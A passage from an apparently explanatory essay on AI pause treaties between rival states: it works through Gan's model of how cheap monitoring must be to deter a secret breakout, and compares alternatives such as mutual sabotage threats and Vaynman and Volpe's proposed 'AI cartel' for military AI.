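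If both countries agree to pause for 36 months, neither improves its AI, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes work late in the pause has more capacity than one that resumes early, so it needs less time to catch up. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The main example sets the restart time to zero.

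Each country gets 2.5 points from joint restraint before paying for monitoring, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a breakout that its rival fails to answer in time. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only 1 point, as in an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

If monitoring would expose a breakout at an average rate of m times per month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m points. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a *critical window* of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would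 reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1, so both countries would still accept the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months.

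The parties could extend that date by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, these measures cut the risk of catastrophe by 32%. As an illustration, Gan applies the same cut to the example's assumed 10% risk under an agreement, which lowers it to 6.8%. Cooperation would then be worth more and cheating would be less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months would be enough, and the agreement could last until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a party that cheated could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

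### What moves the date

Gan stresses that the payoffs and costs are illustrative and that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The dates are not forecasts for a real treaty, and they change substantially under different assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
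| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| An unpaused race to top-expert AI takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The result for equal compute counts against the argument that rivals need parity before they can agree. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the two could make a deal.

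The whole effect comes from the growth of compute. Gan takes that growth as given, but a treaty could also cap the number of chips, as MIRI's draft allows. The window would then stop shrinking, at least until better algorithms had the same effect as more chips. Plan A lets compute grow and includes a pause of about five years, so it would depend heavily on cheap monitoring and a fast response.

Another assumption is that the leader suffers a decisive loss as soon as the follower passes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

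The example also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. An unanswered breakout has a payoff of 3.2 because Gan puts its risk of catastrophe at 20%. If governments put that risk above 34%, the payoff would fall below the 2.5 from joint restraint, and neither country would want to break out if it trusted the other to show restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this situation. Monitoring would then serve only to reassure each side that the other was not racing.

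But extreme danger can also weaken the response to cheating. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to respond to a breakout becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

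Deterrence in this model is also a modest standard, because a party that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require about six times as much monitoring. Each party would lose about 5.2 points as a result, far more than the 1.5 it gains. A government that regarded a successful breakout as intolerable would not sign on these terms.

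Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat those resources as negligible and count the secrets that monitoring reveals. A real agreement would both use resources and reveal secrets. If losing the secrets harmed each country as much as using the resources did, the total harm would be twice Gan's figure, and no agreement could start in the example.

### Threatening sabotage instead

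Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state close to achieving dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each state would use its own spies to watch the others, so none would have to admit inspectors.

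Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would reliably work. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large project, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country risking war over work that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

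A defender could also reply that threats of small attacks are more believable than threats of air strikes. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, agrees that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. But attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage. And a state that expects its sabotage to stay hidden has little fear of retaliation, so it could attack a rival that was far from superintelligence.

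Retaliation in kind may not deter the weaker side either. Mueller, citing earlier work with two colleagues, compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who might gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. China, for example, could accept losing some of its own data centres if it destroyed better American ones.

Mutual sabotage also works only if each side stays vulnerable. Governments and companies have strong reasons to protect their data centres, and Mueller notes that the American industry would be hard to keep deliberately exposed because it is large and has many private owners. Nuclear deterrence did not require states to choose to stay vulnerable, because missiles are physically hard to stop. A state would also struggle to be sure when to strike, because evidence of an advance in AI is easy to dispute.

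Sabotage would be more useful as the penalty within an agreement. Inspectors could provide better evidence of a breakout, and a leader unwilling to restart a dangerous race would have another way to respond. But every data centre a party declared would also become a target.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose a different way out of the dead zone. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would make military AI easier to recognise without limiting AI itself. Members might have to put a digital watermark in every military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions explainable. States outside the group would have to adopt the same standards to obtain advanced military AI.

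The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. In Perry World House's collection, Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies might accept such rules. First, certified goods can sell for more, as some timber does. Second, companies fear exclusion. The American chemical industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Third, governments can provide help that companies cannot provide themselves, such as the customs checks that support diamond certification.

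Watermarks would help outsiders recognise the systems that honest members declared, but a cheat would leave the mark off and call its military system civilian. Vaynman and Volpe would add regular audits. However, auditors looking for unmarked systems would need the same access that caused the original problem.

The cartel would also leave the race to superintelligence unrestricted, since members could train models as powerful as they liked. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if the first state to reach AGI gained no overwhelming advantage and any secret lead were short. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes instead that superintelligence would be decisive. If that is right, then by Vaynman and Volpe's account the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any state to join.
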